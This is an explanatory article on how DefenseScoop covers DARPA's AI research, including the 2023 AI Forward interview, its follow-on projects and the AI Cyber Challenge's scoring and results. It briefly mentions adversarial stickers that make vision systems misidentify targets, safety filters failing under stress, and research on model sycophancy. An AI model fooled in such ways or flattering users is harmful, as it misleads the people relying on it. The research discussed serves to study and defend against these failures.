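# DefenseScoop's reporting on DARPA's AI research and the AI Cyber Challenge

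## DefenseScoop, DARPA and how the one reports on the other

DefenseScoop is an American trade news site about technology in the US military. It covers the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), among other agencies. DARPA funds high-risk research for the armed forces and has paid for work on artificial intelligence since the 1960s. Since DefenseScoop opened in 2022, that work has included AI Forward, a 2023 effort to find new ways to make AI reliable enough for missions in which failure can kill people. It has also included the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that ended in August 2025 for systems that find and fix software flaws without human help, and several programs that measure military AI or attack it to expose its weaknesses. Few people outside the defense world read DARPA solicitations or contractors' technical papers. Those who hear of this research probably do so through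 the press, so what they learn depends heavily on how reporters get their stories and what those reporters can check.

### The site and its owner

Scoop News Group, a Washington company that runs news sites and conferences about government technology, launched DefenseScoop on September 13, 2022. Until then, the company had covered the military in FedScoop, its site on the federal government. Scoop News Group (2022) announced a small staff: Billy Mitchell, who already edited FedScoop, as editor-in-chief, Jon Harper as managing editor, and Brandi Vincent and Mark Pomerleau as reporters. The site was meant for Pentagon readers, from rank-and-file technology staff to senior decision-makers, and for the companies that supply them. Goldy Kamali, the group's founder and chief executive, cited "long-standing friendships and relationships" with defense leaders in the announcement. A general newspaper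 would be unlikely to advertise such ties to the people it covers, but closeness to the field is much of what a trade publication sells.

The launch came at the start of Defense Tech Week, a series of events that the group also runs as a business. Scoop News Group's *2024 DefenseTechWeek Sponsorships*, the price list for that year's edition, offered companies three packages priced from $95,000 to $250,000. A sponsor got 3,000 to 10,000 sales leads, depending on the package, and one or two video interviews with its executives, which would run on DefenseScoop's website and in its newsletter. Two of the packages added a speaking slot at DefenseTalks, the week's main conference. The group advertised 10,000 attendees, 70% of them from government and 30% industry executives. These figures come from the seller and describe conference-goers rather than readers, but they make it clear that contractors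 pay to reach officials.

Companies can also buy articles on DefenseScoop. These run under the byline "Scoop News Group", with a disclosure that the publisher's content studio produced them separately from the editorial department and that the sponsor paid for them and had input. DefenseScoop's author page for the byline, *Scoop News Group*, lists eight items, five of which feature people from GDIT, the information technology arm of the contractor General Dynamics.

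Reporting and paid content are separated more clearly on the website than at conferences. DefenseScoop illustrated one of the paid articles with a photograph from GDIT's "Battlespace of the Future" summit that shows Mitchell on a panel with an Army brigadier general and a man from another General Dynamics company. Scoop News Group states in its job advertisements that it expects DefenseScoop's reporters to moderate panels and appear at events, partly to "grow the DefenseScoop brand". The DefenseScoop 50 is an annual prize for people in the field that the site covers.

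No evidence ties a sponsor to any DefenseScoop story about DARPA, and reporting from an industry event can be critical. *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026) drew on a panel at a forum of the software company Datadog, and its subheadline included a warning that some early results "haven't lived up to the hype". The events business is more likely to affect whom reporters talk to and how hard they press. The publisher's events staff recruit as speakers the same officials its reporters need as sources, which gives the publisher a reason to stay on good terms with them.

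Scoop News Group runs five sites besides DefenseScoop, and most of them cover a particular part of government. FedScoop follows federal agencies, particularly the civilian ones, StateScoop follows state and local governments, and EdScoop follows universities. DefenseScoop covers the military's "adoption and use of emerging technologies", according to its job advertisement. CyberScoop covers a subject, cybersecurity, across both government and industry. The company opened it for security executives in both sectors in October 2016, six years before DefenseScoop launched (Scoop News Group, 2016).

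A DARPA cybersecurity project could therefore fit in either CyberScoop or DefenseScoop. The group's detailed report on the final of the AI Cyber Challenge ran in CyberScoop, even though DARPA is a Pentagon agency. But DefenseScoop also lists cybersecurity on its menu, and it published Drew F. Lawrence's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026), about Project Griffin, an Army plan for AI agents that would take in data from the service's network sensors and act against intruders automatically. The group may assign stories by who uses the technology, with Army networks going to DefenseScoop and software used by everyone going to CyberScoop, but it has published no such rule. Readers who check only DefenseScoop will miss some of the group's reporting on DARPA's security research.

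### How DARPA works

DARPA does very little research itself. Its staff choose problems, pay outside teams to work on them and monitor the results. The President's budget request for fiscal year 2027 includes $5.039 billion for DARPA, which it would spend through six technical offices. The staff is small for that budget. In 2016 DARPA counted about 220 government employees in those offices, including nearly 100 program managers, who oversaw about 250 programs.

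The program manager is the central figure. According to DARPA's *Program Managers*, these people conceive, plan and oversee the research, set the milestones, and typically stay for less than five years. They come from universities, companies, the military and other agencies. They don't do the technical work themselves. An official who recruits them said at a 2024 session for would-be bidders that managers must therefore be able to motivate others, so DARPA tests how candidates communicate and take feedback (DARPA, 2024). Candidates first write up an idea and revise it. The official then often asks what other ideas they have, to rule out anyone with only one, and those who pass go on to interviews with serving managers.

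Short terms keep ideas moving through the agency, but they also make it harder to report on. A program can easily outlast the person who started it, so a reporter who asks four years later what became of a promise may find that whoever made it has left.

Once a program is approved, the office publishes a solicitation, usually a broad agency announcement, which is a public document that describes a research problem and invites proposals. Some announcements cover a single program, while others cover all of an office's interests so that teams can submit unexpected ideas. DARPA chooses among the proposals and signs agreements with the winners, whom it calls performers and who may be large defense contractors, startups or university laboratories. DARPA's *Offices* lists the legal forms as contracts, grants, cooperative agreements and "other transactions", which are flexible agreements exempt from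 many ordinary procurement rules. If the work succeeds, a "transition partner", either a military service or a company, puts it into use.

DARPA also runs prize challenges, in which it sets a task, lets teams compete and rewards those that perform, instead of choosing a team by its proposal and funding the work. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2020) records that DARPA closed its Launch Challenge, a contest for rocket companies, without a winner in 2020, after three teams had qualified for the final event. It also describes a hypersonic test vehicle that exploded in 2011, nine minutes into a planned 30-minute flight. DARPA deliberately takes on risky work and expects some of it to fail, so news of a program's launch is better read as a report of what the agency intends to do. DARPA still gives several teams the same task at once, as in its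 current D2 Sprint, where teams around the country are building AI tools that assess battlefield casualties, recommend treatment and keep the medical record.

Most of the AI programs that concern DefenseScoop's readers come from one of DARPA's six offices, the Information Processing Techniques Office, which was called the Information Innovation Office (I2O) until May 2026. DARPA's *About the Information Processing Techniques Office* divides the office's work into three areas. The AI area aims for systems that use far less energy, that soldiers can understand and trust, and whose actions stay in line with human interests. A second area covers security and privacy, and a third covers hidden weaknesses in very large systems such as power grids and supply chains.

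DARPA also uses AI outside that office. Matt Turek, then I2O's deputy director, said in March 2024 that about 70% of DARPA's programs used AI, machine learning or autonomy in some form. The figure comes from a Pentagon news item, the Department of War's *DARPA Aims to Develop AI, Autonomy Applications Warfighters Can Trust*, which the trade site ASDNews (2024) reprinted verbatim, including the headline. DefenseScoop does more than this kind of reprinting, which is the low end of defense journalism.

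### What DefenseScoop publishes about DARPA

The site's DARPA stories come in a few recurring kinds, one of which is the interview with an official. On March 31, 2023, Brandi Vincent published DefenseScoop's *How DARPA’s AI Forward program seeks ‘new directions’* (2023), a long conversation with Turek that gave an early look at the initiative. On April 14, DefenseScoop released a podcast episode with him on what AI chatbots mean for national security.

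DefenseScoop also reports news of DARPA's organization and leaders. Its *Why DARPA just renamed and reshaped 2 key technology offices* (2026) appeared on May 26, 2026, six days after DARPA (2026) posted its own notice of the change. Much of the story quotes DARPA's in-house podcast, but the reporter also questioned the agency, and the answers were useful to anyone seeking its funding. DARPA said that I2O's standing call for proposals was on hold and that a revised one would follow within weeks. It expected to leave its other technical offices unchanged in the near term.

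Reports on solicitations serve the same readers more directly, since a solicitation means funds are available. In 2025 or early 2026, for example, DefenseScoop ran a story on "Deep Thoughts", a program for autonomous underwater drones.

The table below lists DefenseScoop stories on DARPA from 2023 to 2026. The site's tag pages, which collect stories by subject, show headlines without dates, so the approximate dates are based on headline order, photo captions and the events reported.

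| Date | Story | Kind | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 31, 2023 | AI Forward and "new directions" for trustworthy AI, by Brandi Vincent | Interview | AI |
| April 14, 2023 | The national security implications of AI chatbots | Podcast | AI |
| 2024 or 2025 | DARPA's interest in a new quantum sensing program | Planned program | Quantum sensing |
| 2025 | The choice of Stephen Winchell as DARPA director | Leadership | Appointment |
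| 2025 or early 2026 | The "Deep Thoughts" solicitation | Solicitation | Underwater drones |
| Spring 2026 | Changes to federal research funds for small businesses | Funding policy | Small business |
| May 26, 2026 | The renaming of two technical offices | Organization | DARPA's structure |
| Summer 2026, before August 2 | The Lift Challenge for heavy-lift drones | Prize challenge | Drones |

The two long pieces in this group with the clearest sourcing, the 2023 interview and the 2026 story on the offices, are limited by quoting only people who work for DARPA. The interview quotes Turek, and the 2026 story quotes a spokesperson, an office director, a deputy director and the host of the agency's podcast. DARPA's rules encourage this, because its public affairs team is the only point of contact for media questions about programs and personnel, and it checks that whatever the agency releases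 complies with Pentagon policy. The limitation hardly matters for a change of office names, since DARPA decides what to call its offices. It matters more when an official describes what a technology can do or why earlier approaches fell short, because a university researcher or a losing bidder could dispute the claim.

The table also gives a rough idea of how much of the coverage concerns AI. DefenseScoop has at least two tags for the agency. Its *DARPA* tag lists four of the stories from 2025 and 2026, and its *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA)* tag lists the same four and two others. None of the six is mainly about AI. Two are about drones, one is about quantum sensing, and the rest cover a new director, small-business funding and the reorganization.

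The count depends, though, on what qualifies as an AI story. An underwater drone that steers itself would fall within Turek's 70%, and in the article on the offices a DARPA deputy director cites the "explosive movement of AI" as one sign that computing has reached a turning point. In the later stories, AI tends to be part of a broader subject. The two stories mainly about AI both date from the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, and rely on the same official.

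DefenseScoop may have kept covering the topic after that. A tag page holds only a handful of headlines, editors may file a story under either tag or neither, and a DARPA story about software security may be in CyberScoop. DefenseScoop certainly kept writing about AI. Lawrence's August 2026 article and Mitchell's November article are both about armed services that want to use AI now, which fits the "adoption and use" in the job advertisement. Research that may take a decade to reach a soldier, if it ever does, fits that brief less well.

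## The AI Forward interview of 2023 and what followed

Brandi Vincent's interview with Matt Turek appeared four months after ChatGPT opened to the public. The same week, more than 1,000 technology leaders and scientists called for a six-month pause on models stronger than GPT-4. Turek's office, I2O, was about to hold two workshops under the name AI Forward, and in the interview he explained why DARPA wanted them.

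### Turek's argument

Turek told DefenseScoop that systems such as ChatGPT were "very compelling and very impressive" but not reliable enough for "life or death decision-making". He could see the Pentagon using GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to draft or summarize documents. For more dangerous work, he wanted research that companies might have no commercial reason to fund. He also worried that rivals might field the same tools before the United States did, and that propagandists could automate both false stories and the sites that carry them, since GPT-4 could quickly build a working website.

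He placed the models in DARPA's three-wave scheme for classifying AI. First-wave systems follow rules that people write, as tax software does. Second-wave systems find statistical patterns in data and use them to classify things or predict what comes next. A third-wave system would understand its surroundings and explain its decisions accurately, and Turek's team expected it to combine rules with statistics. He put ChatGPT in the second wave and said he hadn't yet seen a successful example of the third. He thought current systems lacked context, so they could reach a goal in a harmful way without accounting for which methods people would accept.

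The scheme conflates how a system is built with what it can do, which looked like a minor flaw in March 2023. A purely statistical model might come to handle context well, and it would then fit neither the second wave nor the third.

Turek then compared building AI with building bridges. An engineer knows what load a bridge must carry and how far it must span, breaks that problem into smaller ones, and relies on standards to choose beams that will hold. He said AI developers have no such method and work like someone who builds a bridge, drives cars and trucks over it, and rebuilds it differently whenever it collapses, "until it stops falling down and we call it good".

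Two of the research areas he named, theory and engineering, follow from this comparison. With the theory, developers would know what a kind of AI system can and can't do before they build it. Engineering would let them assemble a system from parts with known behavior and know how the parts will work together. The remaining area, human-AI teaming, concerns machines that work fluently with people of varied backgrounds. Turek said the effort might also produce something as simple as new benchmarks, since tests designed for human intelligence may not be valid for machines that work differently.

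### How far the bridge analogy holds

Building a system from verified parts requires a precise statement of what each part does and under what conditions, a proof that the parts still behave that way when connected, and a description of the conditions the whole system will encounter.

Programmers can do this for some software. They write a specification, such as a rule that a program will never write outside its assigned memory, and then use formal methods (mathematical proofs about code) to show that the program obeys it. DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program did this with military vehicles, including Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter. Kathleen Fisher (2025), I2O's director at the time of AI Forward, reported in a keynote that skilled red teams, groups authorized to attack a system, failed to compromise the program's hardened platform.

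A trained neural network doesn't divide as neatly into separate parts. Developers train a network on examples because nobody can write a full specification for a task like recognizing a tank. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights together to reduce the error of the whole network, so no layer has an assigned job that an engineer could check separately. Each layer also depends on the particular signals that training led its neighboring layers to produce. Engineers can connect a finished network to other components, but they can't pick its inner parts from a catalog as they would pick beams.

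War adds a further difficulty because an enemy can choose inputs that make an AI system fail. Turek gave an example in *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), the transcript of an event at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He said a carefully designed sticker can make a vision system mistake a tank for a school bus. Good results on ordinary inputs therefore reveal little about how a system will handle inputs designed to fool it.

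The analogy somewhat overstates how well engineers understand bridges. Engineers built the first Tacoma Narrows Bridge from well-understood parts, and it fell in 1940, four months after opening, because wind made the deck twist in a way its designers hadn't considered. The analogy also slightly understates how well researchers can verify AI. At the same event, Turek described how researchers in DARPA's Assured Autonomy program had applied formal methods to a machine learning system that avoids other aircraft, and had tested it on a real plane. That task suits proof because an engineer can state a safe distance in numbers, whereas a good answer from a chatbot has no comparably short definition.

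### What the access gained

DARPA (2023) announced AI Forward on February 24, five weeks before DefenseScoop published what it called an "early preview". The announcement gave the workshop dates and described the same three research areas in nearly the same words. Applications closed on March 20, so anyone who first learned of the workshops from DefenseScoop's article was eleven days too late to apply. Turek also gave an interview to Josh Luckenbaugh before the June workshop. In the resulting article, *DARPA Hosts Workshops To Develop 'Trustworthy AI'*, he called industry's systems "highly capable" and then corrected himself to "seemingly capable".

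Vincent's article adds Turek's reasoning. DARPA's announcement doesn't include the bridge, the waves of AI, or the admission that the agency had yet to see third-wave AI work. The article is far more useful than the announcement for a reader who wants to know why DARPA distrusted language models.

No one else in the article responds to Turek. A specialist in verifying neural networks could have explained what researchers can already prove about small networks and why proofs take more computation as networks grow. A critic of the three waves could have asked why future systems would need hand-written rules. Vincent mentioned the open letter on pausing AI but quoted no signatories. The article also omits AI Next, DARPA's campaign for the next wave of AI. The agency had spent more than $2 billion on the campaign since 2018, according to DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence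 for national security*. Turek said that he knew of no successful third-wave system, so the obvious follow-up question was what that money had bought.

Many researchers outside DARPA agreed with his central claim, that developers build large models first and discover their abilities afterwards, so an outside expert probably wouldn't have refuted it. The expert would have been more useful in judging whether DARPA's proposed remedy was plausible.

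### The workshops

About 200 people attended the two workshops in the summer of 2023, one online and one in Boston. Fisher described them that October in DARPA's *AI Forward Recap Q&A* (2023), an interview with the agency's public affairs staff. Government AI experts chose the participants from written applications, and the facilitation company, KnowInnovation, capped each workshop at 100. Fisher turned away people who only wanted to watch because she thought they would discourage the rest.

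Participants answered prompts such as "Wouldn't it be great if" on sticky notes and put them on a wall. Small groups then worked out what an idea would require, while people assigned to the task questioned whether it was possible. An idea advanced if enough participants wanted to keep working on it. They cut about 800 ideas, many of them overlapping, to 35. They also wrote three-page papers and made 10-minute videos about their ideas.

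Most of the enthusiasm was for the human side of the problem, which a reader of the interview might not have expected. Popular themes included aligning AI with human intentions, describing social norms and values, and defending against people who exploit those values as a weapon. Some participants also proposed systems made of several cooperating AIs, or AI that can reason about its own strengths and weaknesses, which are closer to Turek's bridge.

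Fisher called the format "wildly successful" less than three months after the second workshop, before DARPA had launched any of the projects that the workshops were meant to inform.

### The three projects

DARPA says the workshops informed three AI Explorations, one more than it had planned. These are short projects meant to start within three months of the call for proposals and show within 18 months of an award whether an idea is feasible. Two of the three concern people working with AI, and the third concerns scientific discovery. None addresses how to build AI from parts with known behavior, a problem closer to later programs such as AI Quantified and AI Forge.

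DARPA's *Friction for Accountability in Conversational Transactions*, or FACT, started from the observation that companies want their chatbots to be effortless to use, which may lead people to accept answers uncritically. The project aims to identify when a system should slow the conversation down, for example by listing its assumptions and asking whether they are valid. The idea came up at the workshops, where participants worried about users "being lulled" by an AI's confident tone.

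FACT produced the most detailed public result of the three. Nath, Graff and colleagues (2025), in *Frictional Agent Alignment Framework*, trained a language model to step in when members of a group hold contradictory beliefs about their task and get them to re-examine their evidence without giving them the solution. People rarely do this unprompted. In recordings of 500 groups solving a logic puzzle with cards, each group made an average of 3.46 such remarks. The researchers therefore had OpenAI's GPT-4o write and score interventions, which gave them 68,618 training examples for the card puzzle, each with a better and a worse intervention.

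They trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, to minimize the average of (1 − β(ΔR + ΔR′))². ΔR measures how far training has shifted the model, compared with a reference model, toward the better intervention and away from the worse one when it is given both the conversation and a description of the disagreement. ΔR′ measures the same shift when the model is given only the conversation. The squared term is smallest when the two shifts add up to 1/β, so β sets how far training should move the model.

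GPT-4o then compared the results with those of the reference model. On the card puzzle, it preferred the new method's interventions 75.7% of the time, against 70.8% for DPO, the best of the standard training methods in that test. On transcripts of real people working out the weights of colored blocks, the figures were 90.9% and 89.0%, a gap within the margin of error. The block transcripts are the better guide to real use, since the model had trained only on simulated versions of those conversations. GPT-4o had also written the training examples for the skill it was judging, although human annotators who checked 100 pairs supported its preferences. Nath and colleagues did not test the system with live groups and called its performance with real people an open question. They also warned that too much friction could halt a collaboration.

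Work on the idea continued in *Dynamic Epistemic Friction in Dialogue* (2025) and *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration* (2025), which both acknowledge the same DARPA award. *From Propositional to Perceptual Asymmetry* (2026) extends the approach to partners who see different things, which the 2025 method didn't cover. Other FACT researchers worked on *BECAREFUL*, a project on users' overreliance on conversational AI and on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. The University of Maryland lists another project, led by Jonathan May. FACT researchers from six universities also organized a workshop in Montreal in October 2025 on how much people should rely on language models, according to DARPA's *Conference on Language Modeling Workshop* (2025).

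*Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams* (Nguyen, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes the second project, in which DARPA uses generative AI to simulate human teammates so that researchers can test human-AI teams without recruiting people for every trial. Nguyen and colleagues explored the approach at Aptima, a Massachusetts company. They analyzed messages from an earlier DARPA study of teams and found that some empathetic replies appeared to raise trust in an AI's recommendations while others appeared to lower it. They also doubted that simulated people could answer trust questionnaires as humans do, and noted that many such models represent only the order of events, not how much time has passed. This is a serious limit for studying trust, which builds and fades over time. Researchers also still need human subjects to check whether the simulated ones are realistic, which reduces the savings.

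The third project, FoundSci, sought an "autonomous scientist" that would form hypotheses and design experiments. Defense One's *DARPA seeks AI-powered ‘autonomous scientist’ to help researchers* (2023) reported that up to $1 million in funding was available. FoundSci's program manager, Alvaro Velasquez, explained in Washington Technology's *Inside DARPA’s search for an 'autonomous scientist' to support its researchers* (2023) that he hoped to repeat for science what AI had done for writing code. DARPA's program page lists no teams or results.

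DARPA's *FoundSci* still states that today's AI can't generate novel hypotheses, which is out of date. *Kosmos* (2025) describes a system from Edison Scientific, a San Francisco company, that works on a research question for up to 12 hours, reading 1,500 papers and running 42,000 lines of code on average. Four of the system's discoveries were new contributions to the scientific literature. AI Forward was supposed to find directions that commercial investment would miss, but in this case a company was pursuing the same goal as DARPA.

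### What has dated since 2023

At the CSIS event in March 2024, Turek described the scaling hypothesis, the idea that larger models trained on more data will keep becoming more intelligent. He said he didn't know how far scaling could go and doubted that existing approaches alone would guarantee human-level intelligence. But he wanted DARPA to hedge its investments in case language models did lead to broadly intelligent systems, an outcome that the three waves hadn't allowed for. The reasoning models that followed, such as DeepSeek R1 in January 2025, combined large scale with new training methods, so they support both the hypothesis and his view that algorithms had to improve.

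He still wanted AI "that we can bet our lives on" without being foolish, which is close to the definition DARPA had given in a podcast in early 2023. His figure for the share of DARPA programs that use AI, 70%, was the same one Fisher had given the previous October. On its AI Forward page, DARPA counts more than 30 programs that aim to explore and advance AI techniques themselves, which is a better measure of how much AI research it funds than the 70% figure.

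Turek later spoke more about measurement and attacks. In an interview reported by the trade site MeriTalk, probably in 2025, he said that developers would struggle to give firm assurances about what is in training data from the open internet. In FedScoop's *DARPA’s Matthew Turek on tackling cyber threats with AI language models*, he said that benchmarks often fail to predict how AI performs in the real world. As in the bridge problem, a model can pass every test its developers thought of and still fail in use.

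His description of what AI can do is now the most outdated part of the interview. In 2023, a quickly built website was a striking example of GPT-4's abilities, and summarizing documents was a suitable military use. Marge (2026), a DARPA program manager, described commercial systems with "high levels of agentic autonomy" in an August talk, *Frontier AI for National Security*. Such systems carry out long tasks on their own. In the slides, Marge also credits two models released in February 2026 with recursive self-improvement, or AI helping to build better AI. Describing second-wave AI as software that classifies and predicts no longer explains much about these systems, even though they still rest on statistical learning.

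Turek's complaint about reliability has held up better. Marge listed opaque decisions and safety filters that fail under stress among the unsolved problems, and said the market "will not solve this organically". Accurate explanation is the part of the third wave that still looks distant. A current model can generate a fluent explanation of a decision, but the explanation may not match what produced the decision.

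## The AI Cyber Challenge: rules, results and reporting

DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) from 2023 to 2025 with the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), its civilian counterpart for medicine. DARPA calls the competing programs cyber reasoning systems. The challenge depended on the fact that a claim that software has a security flaw is easier to check than most of what an AI system produces. The finder can supply an input that makes the program crash, and anyone can rerun it after a repair.

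### Two years of competition

DARPA opened the challenge on August 9, 2023, at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. DARPA (2023) explained that it chose open-source software as the target because such code runs in everything from cars to power grids, and volunteers often develop it. Up to seven small businesses could get funding to take part, and other teams entered without it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to give competitors access to their technology. DARPA had held a similar contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, from 2014 to 2016, but its competitors' systems worked on simplified programs and had no large language models.

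The semifinal ended in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in the same city. Organizers had planted flaws, called synthetic vulnerabilities, in copies of five widely used projects, including the Linux kernel and the database SQLite. Nearly 40 systems together found 22 of the planted flaws and patched 15, according to DARPA (2024). Team Atlanta's system also found a zero-day in SQLite, a real vulnerability that the maintainers didn't know about. DARPA had planned to choose up to five finalists but chose seven. It gave each team $2 million on the condition that they release their systems as open source after the final.

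DARPA announced the winners at DEF CON on August 8, 2025, weeks after the systems had competed. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), the winning team's technical report, says the scored round began on June 26, after three unscored practice rounds. It ran for about 143 hours, and people then reviewed the patches.

### What a system received and how it scored

For each project, a system received the source code, build instructions and, in nearly all cases, "harnesses", small programs that feed inputs to one part of the software. The harnesses came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source projects by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs until something breaks. In 16 of the 48 scored projects, the system had 12 hours to find flaws anywhere in the code. In the other 32, it also received a set of recent code changes and had six hours to find flaws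 those changes had introduced.

Up to eight projects could be open at once. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models during the round. Its system could use the internet only for approved commercial models and whatever it needed to build itself.

The fullest account of the rules and results is by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"). They had the organizers' database and all seven finalists' code. They were not disinterested, since the group includes members of Team Atlanta, two other finalist teams and the company that ran the competition. They list four kinds of submission:

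| Submission | What it had to do | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability | Supply an input that makes the software crash or misbehave | 1 to 2 |
| Patch | Remove the flaw and keep the software working | 3 to 6 |
| Assessment | Judge whether a bug report from another tool is valid | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle | Link the submissions that concern the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

Language models are known to invent bugs. CyberScoop's report on the semifinal, *DARPA competition shows promise of using AI to find and patch bugs*, explained that the proof guards against this because the organizers have to reproduce the crash. In the semifinal, teams could score for a patch only if their own system had first proved the flaw, which hurt systems that were better at fixing flaws than finding them. In the final, organizers tested each patch against the crashing inputs from every team.

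Patching a vulnerability carried three times the weight of finding one, as DARPA (2025) had announced that March. An immediate proof or patch earned full points, and a last-minute one earned half. The organizers then multiplied a system's total on each project by a factor for accuracy. The published examples fit the formula 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of submissions that were correct. A system that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing, one right half the time lost 6%, and one right 40% of the time lost 13%. These penalties are mild, and a volunteer would probably object more strongly if half the patches they received were bad.

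### How ATLANTIS worked

Team Atlanta brought together researchers from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, KAIST and POSTECH. Their system, ATLANTIS, started a separate manager for each project, so that a failure on one wouldn't stop work on the others. Each manager built the software, divided the project's share of the budget and started the modules that looked for bugs.

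One ATLANTIS module handled C, another handled Java, and a third handled both. The modules ran several fuzzers in parallel and passed promising inputs between them. Random changes to an input rarely produce a valid file in a format such as PDF, so language models read the code and wrote scripts that generated inputs in the right format. ATLANTIS also used symbolic execution, which treats an input as a set of unknowns and solves for values that would take the program down a chosen path.

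When a module reported a crash, the manager reproduced it in a copy of the organizers' environment and compared it with earlier crashes to avoid repairing the same flaw twice. If the crash was new, the manager submitted it, then sent it to eight patching agents with different designs and stopped when one produced a patch that passed the tests. The team had also trained a small language model to find the code relevant to a repair.

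Kim and colleagues counted 1,003 crashing inputs in the competition logs, which are incomplete. Of these, 118 passed the organizers' automatic check, and 84 of the 118 came from the module that handled both languages.

### The results in the press

CyberScoop's *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery* reported that the finalists found 77% of the planted vulnerabilities and patched 61%, in an average of 45 minutes. They also found 18 zero-days, six in C and 12 in Java, and patched 11 of the Java flaws but none in C. Team Atlanta won $4 million. Trail of Bits, a New York security company, won $3 million, and Theori, a team of American and South Korean researchers, won $1.5 million.

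The percentages were right when CyberScoop published them. The systems had found 54 flaws and patched 43, and organizers believed they had planted 70. The organizers later corrected the total to 63, which raises the rates to 86% found and 68% patched. An editor's note in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) explains the change, but the main text now mislabels the 68% as a share of the vulnerabilities that teams identified, when it is a share of all 63. The systems patched 80% of the 54 they identified.

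CyberScoop also counted Microsoft among the companies that each donated $350,000 in model credits for the final, while DARPA names only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. CyberScoop put the original field at 90 teams, but Zhang and colleagues put it at 42.

DefenseScoop appears to have run no story of its own on either round. A Trail of Bits (2024) blog post linked to semifinal coverage in CyberScoop, Axios, NextGov and The Register, but none in DefenseScoop. Other defense publications covered the final, including Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws*, and Inside Defense, where Friedman (2025) reported on the announcement in *DARPA, health officials emphasize magnitude of AI Cyber Challenge*.

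CyberScoop's report on the final quotes only government officials by name. The headline percentages don't measure the quality of the patches, which a maintainer of one of the target projects could have judged.

### What the combined totals hide

DARPA's percentages count a flaw as found if any of the seven systems found it, so they reflect what running all seven together could achieve, which nobody outside the competition is likely to do. Individual teams' results were lower and varied widely. The table's counts of proved flaws come from Kim and colleagues, and its counts of correct patches are calculated from the submission counts and accuracy rates in Zhang and colleagues.

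| Team | Final score | Flaws proved | Correct patches | Patches submitted | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 | 31 | 37 | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 | 19 | 24 | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 34 | 20 | 63 | $31,800 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 28 | 14 | 60 | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 28 | 11 | 11 | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 | 3 | 4 | $39,800 |
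| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | 1 | 3 | $7,800 |

Even the winner, then, found at most 43 of the 63 planted flaws (68%) and correctly patched at most 31 (49%). The true figures may be a little lower, because real flaws also earned points and some of the winner's finds and patches may have been for those.

DARPA's best-known cost estimate is an average of about $152 per "competition task," a term it didn't define. DARPA compared this with the bounties that companies pay for bug reports, which run from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands. The seven teams spent $355,500 in the scored round, or about $960 per team for each project. Team Atlanta spent about $3,300 for each correct patch, and Theori, the cheapest of the top three by this measure, spent about $1,600. Those sums are many times $152 and leave out two years of development, though they may still compare well with the cost of expert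 labor.

### Why Team Atlanta won

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of ATLANTIS's lead to its reliability rather than to better AI. ATLANTIS scored in all seven phases of the round, while Trail of Bits and Theori stopped gaining much ground around the middle. They probably stalled because of one version of Wireshark, a program for analyzing network traffic, whose compiled files took up about a terabyte and could fill a system's disks. Lacrosse's central scheduler ran out of memory and never recovered. 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its patch points to a bug in its submission code, which is why it had only three correct patches despite proving 41 flaws. ATLANTIS failed too, on every challenge based on Apache POI, a Java library for office documents, but it continued with the rest.

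Theori lost second place to Trail of Bits because of the accuracy penalty. It had more points before the penalty, which took away 16.3, and finished 8.7 points behind. Only 20 of its 63 patches were correct, largely because its system submitted bursts of bad patches on one or two challenges. The difference between the two teams' prize money was $1.5 million.

To find out how hard the challenges were, Zhang and colleagues ran simpler tools on the same 63 flaws. Parallel fuzzing without a language model found 34 of them, 30 of the 40 in C and four of the 23 in Java, where inputs often have to follow stricter formats. To test repairs, they gave each tool an input that triggered the flaw. A minimal patching agent taken from ATLANTIS fixed 31 and Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, fixed 33, both with models from 2025. They concluded that a system that applied such techniques reliably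 under competition conditions would have placed in the top three.

Language models still made a difference. Six of the seven systems each found between seven and 16 flaws that fuzzing alone had missed, with 22 distinct flaws in total. Some could be reached only by an input that matched a particular text pattern or was compressed in the right way. A model can work out such an input from the code, but a fuzzer seldom produces one by chance. Fifteen of the 22 flaws were in projects where the system had received the recent code changes, so the models did best when they had a rough location to search.

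### How far planted flaws predict real ones

Most of the planted flaws were new but modeled on old, real ones, so that language models couldn't have seen the answers in training. That makes them a fairer test than published bugs, but some were easier than real bugs. In the projects that came with recent changes, the changes containing a planted flaw ran from 163 to 1,407 lines. Changes without one, which organizers included as places to look for real flaws, ran from 3,200 lines to more than a million. A few planted flaws were backdoors marked with the word "flag", as in hacking contests, and a system only had to delete them. Organizers also deliberately made many of the flaws in Wireshark and two other projects easy to find, so they could test repair there.

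Nobody knows how many real flaws the 54 million lines of code contained, so the 86% detection rate for planted flaws has no real-world equivalent. Repair rates are easier to compare. In a later recount, Zhang and colleagues counted 25 zero-days instead of 18. The teams had patched 12 of the 25, or 48%, compared with 80% of the planted flaws that their systems found. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the headline rates overstate how well the systems perform on real software.

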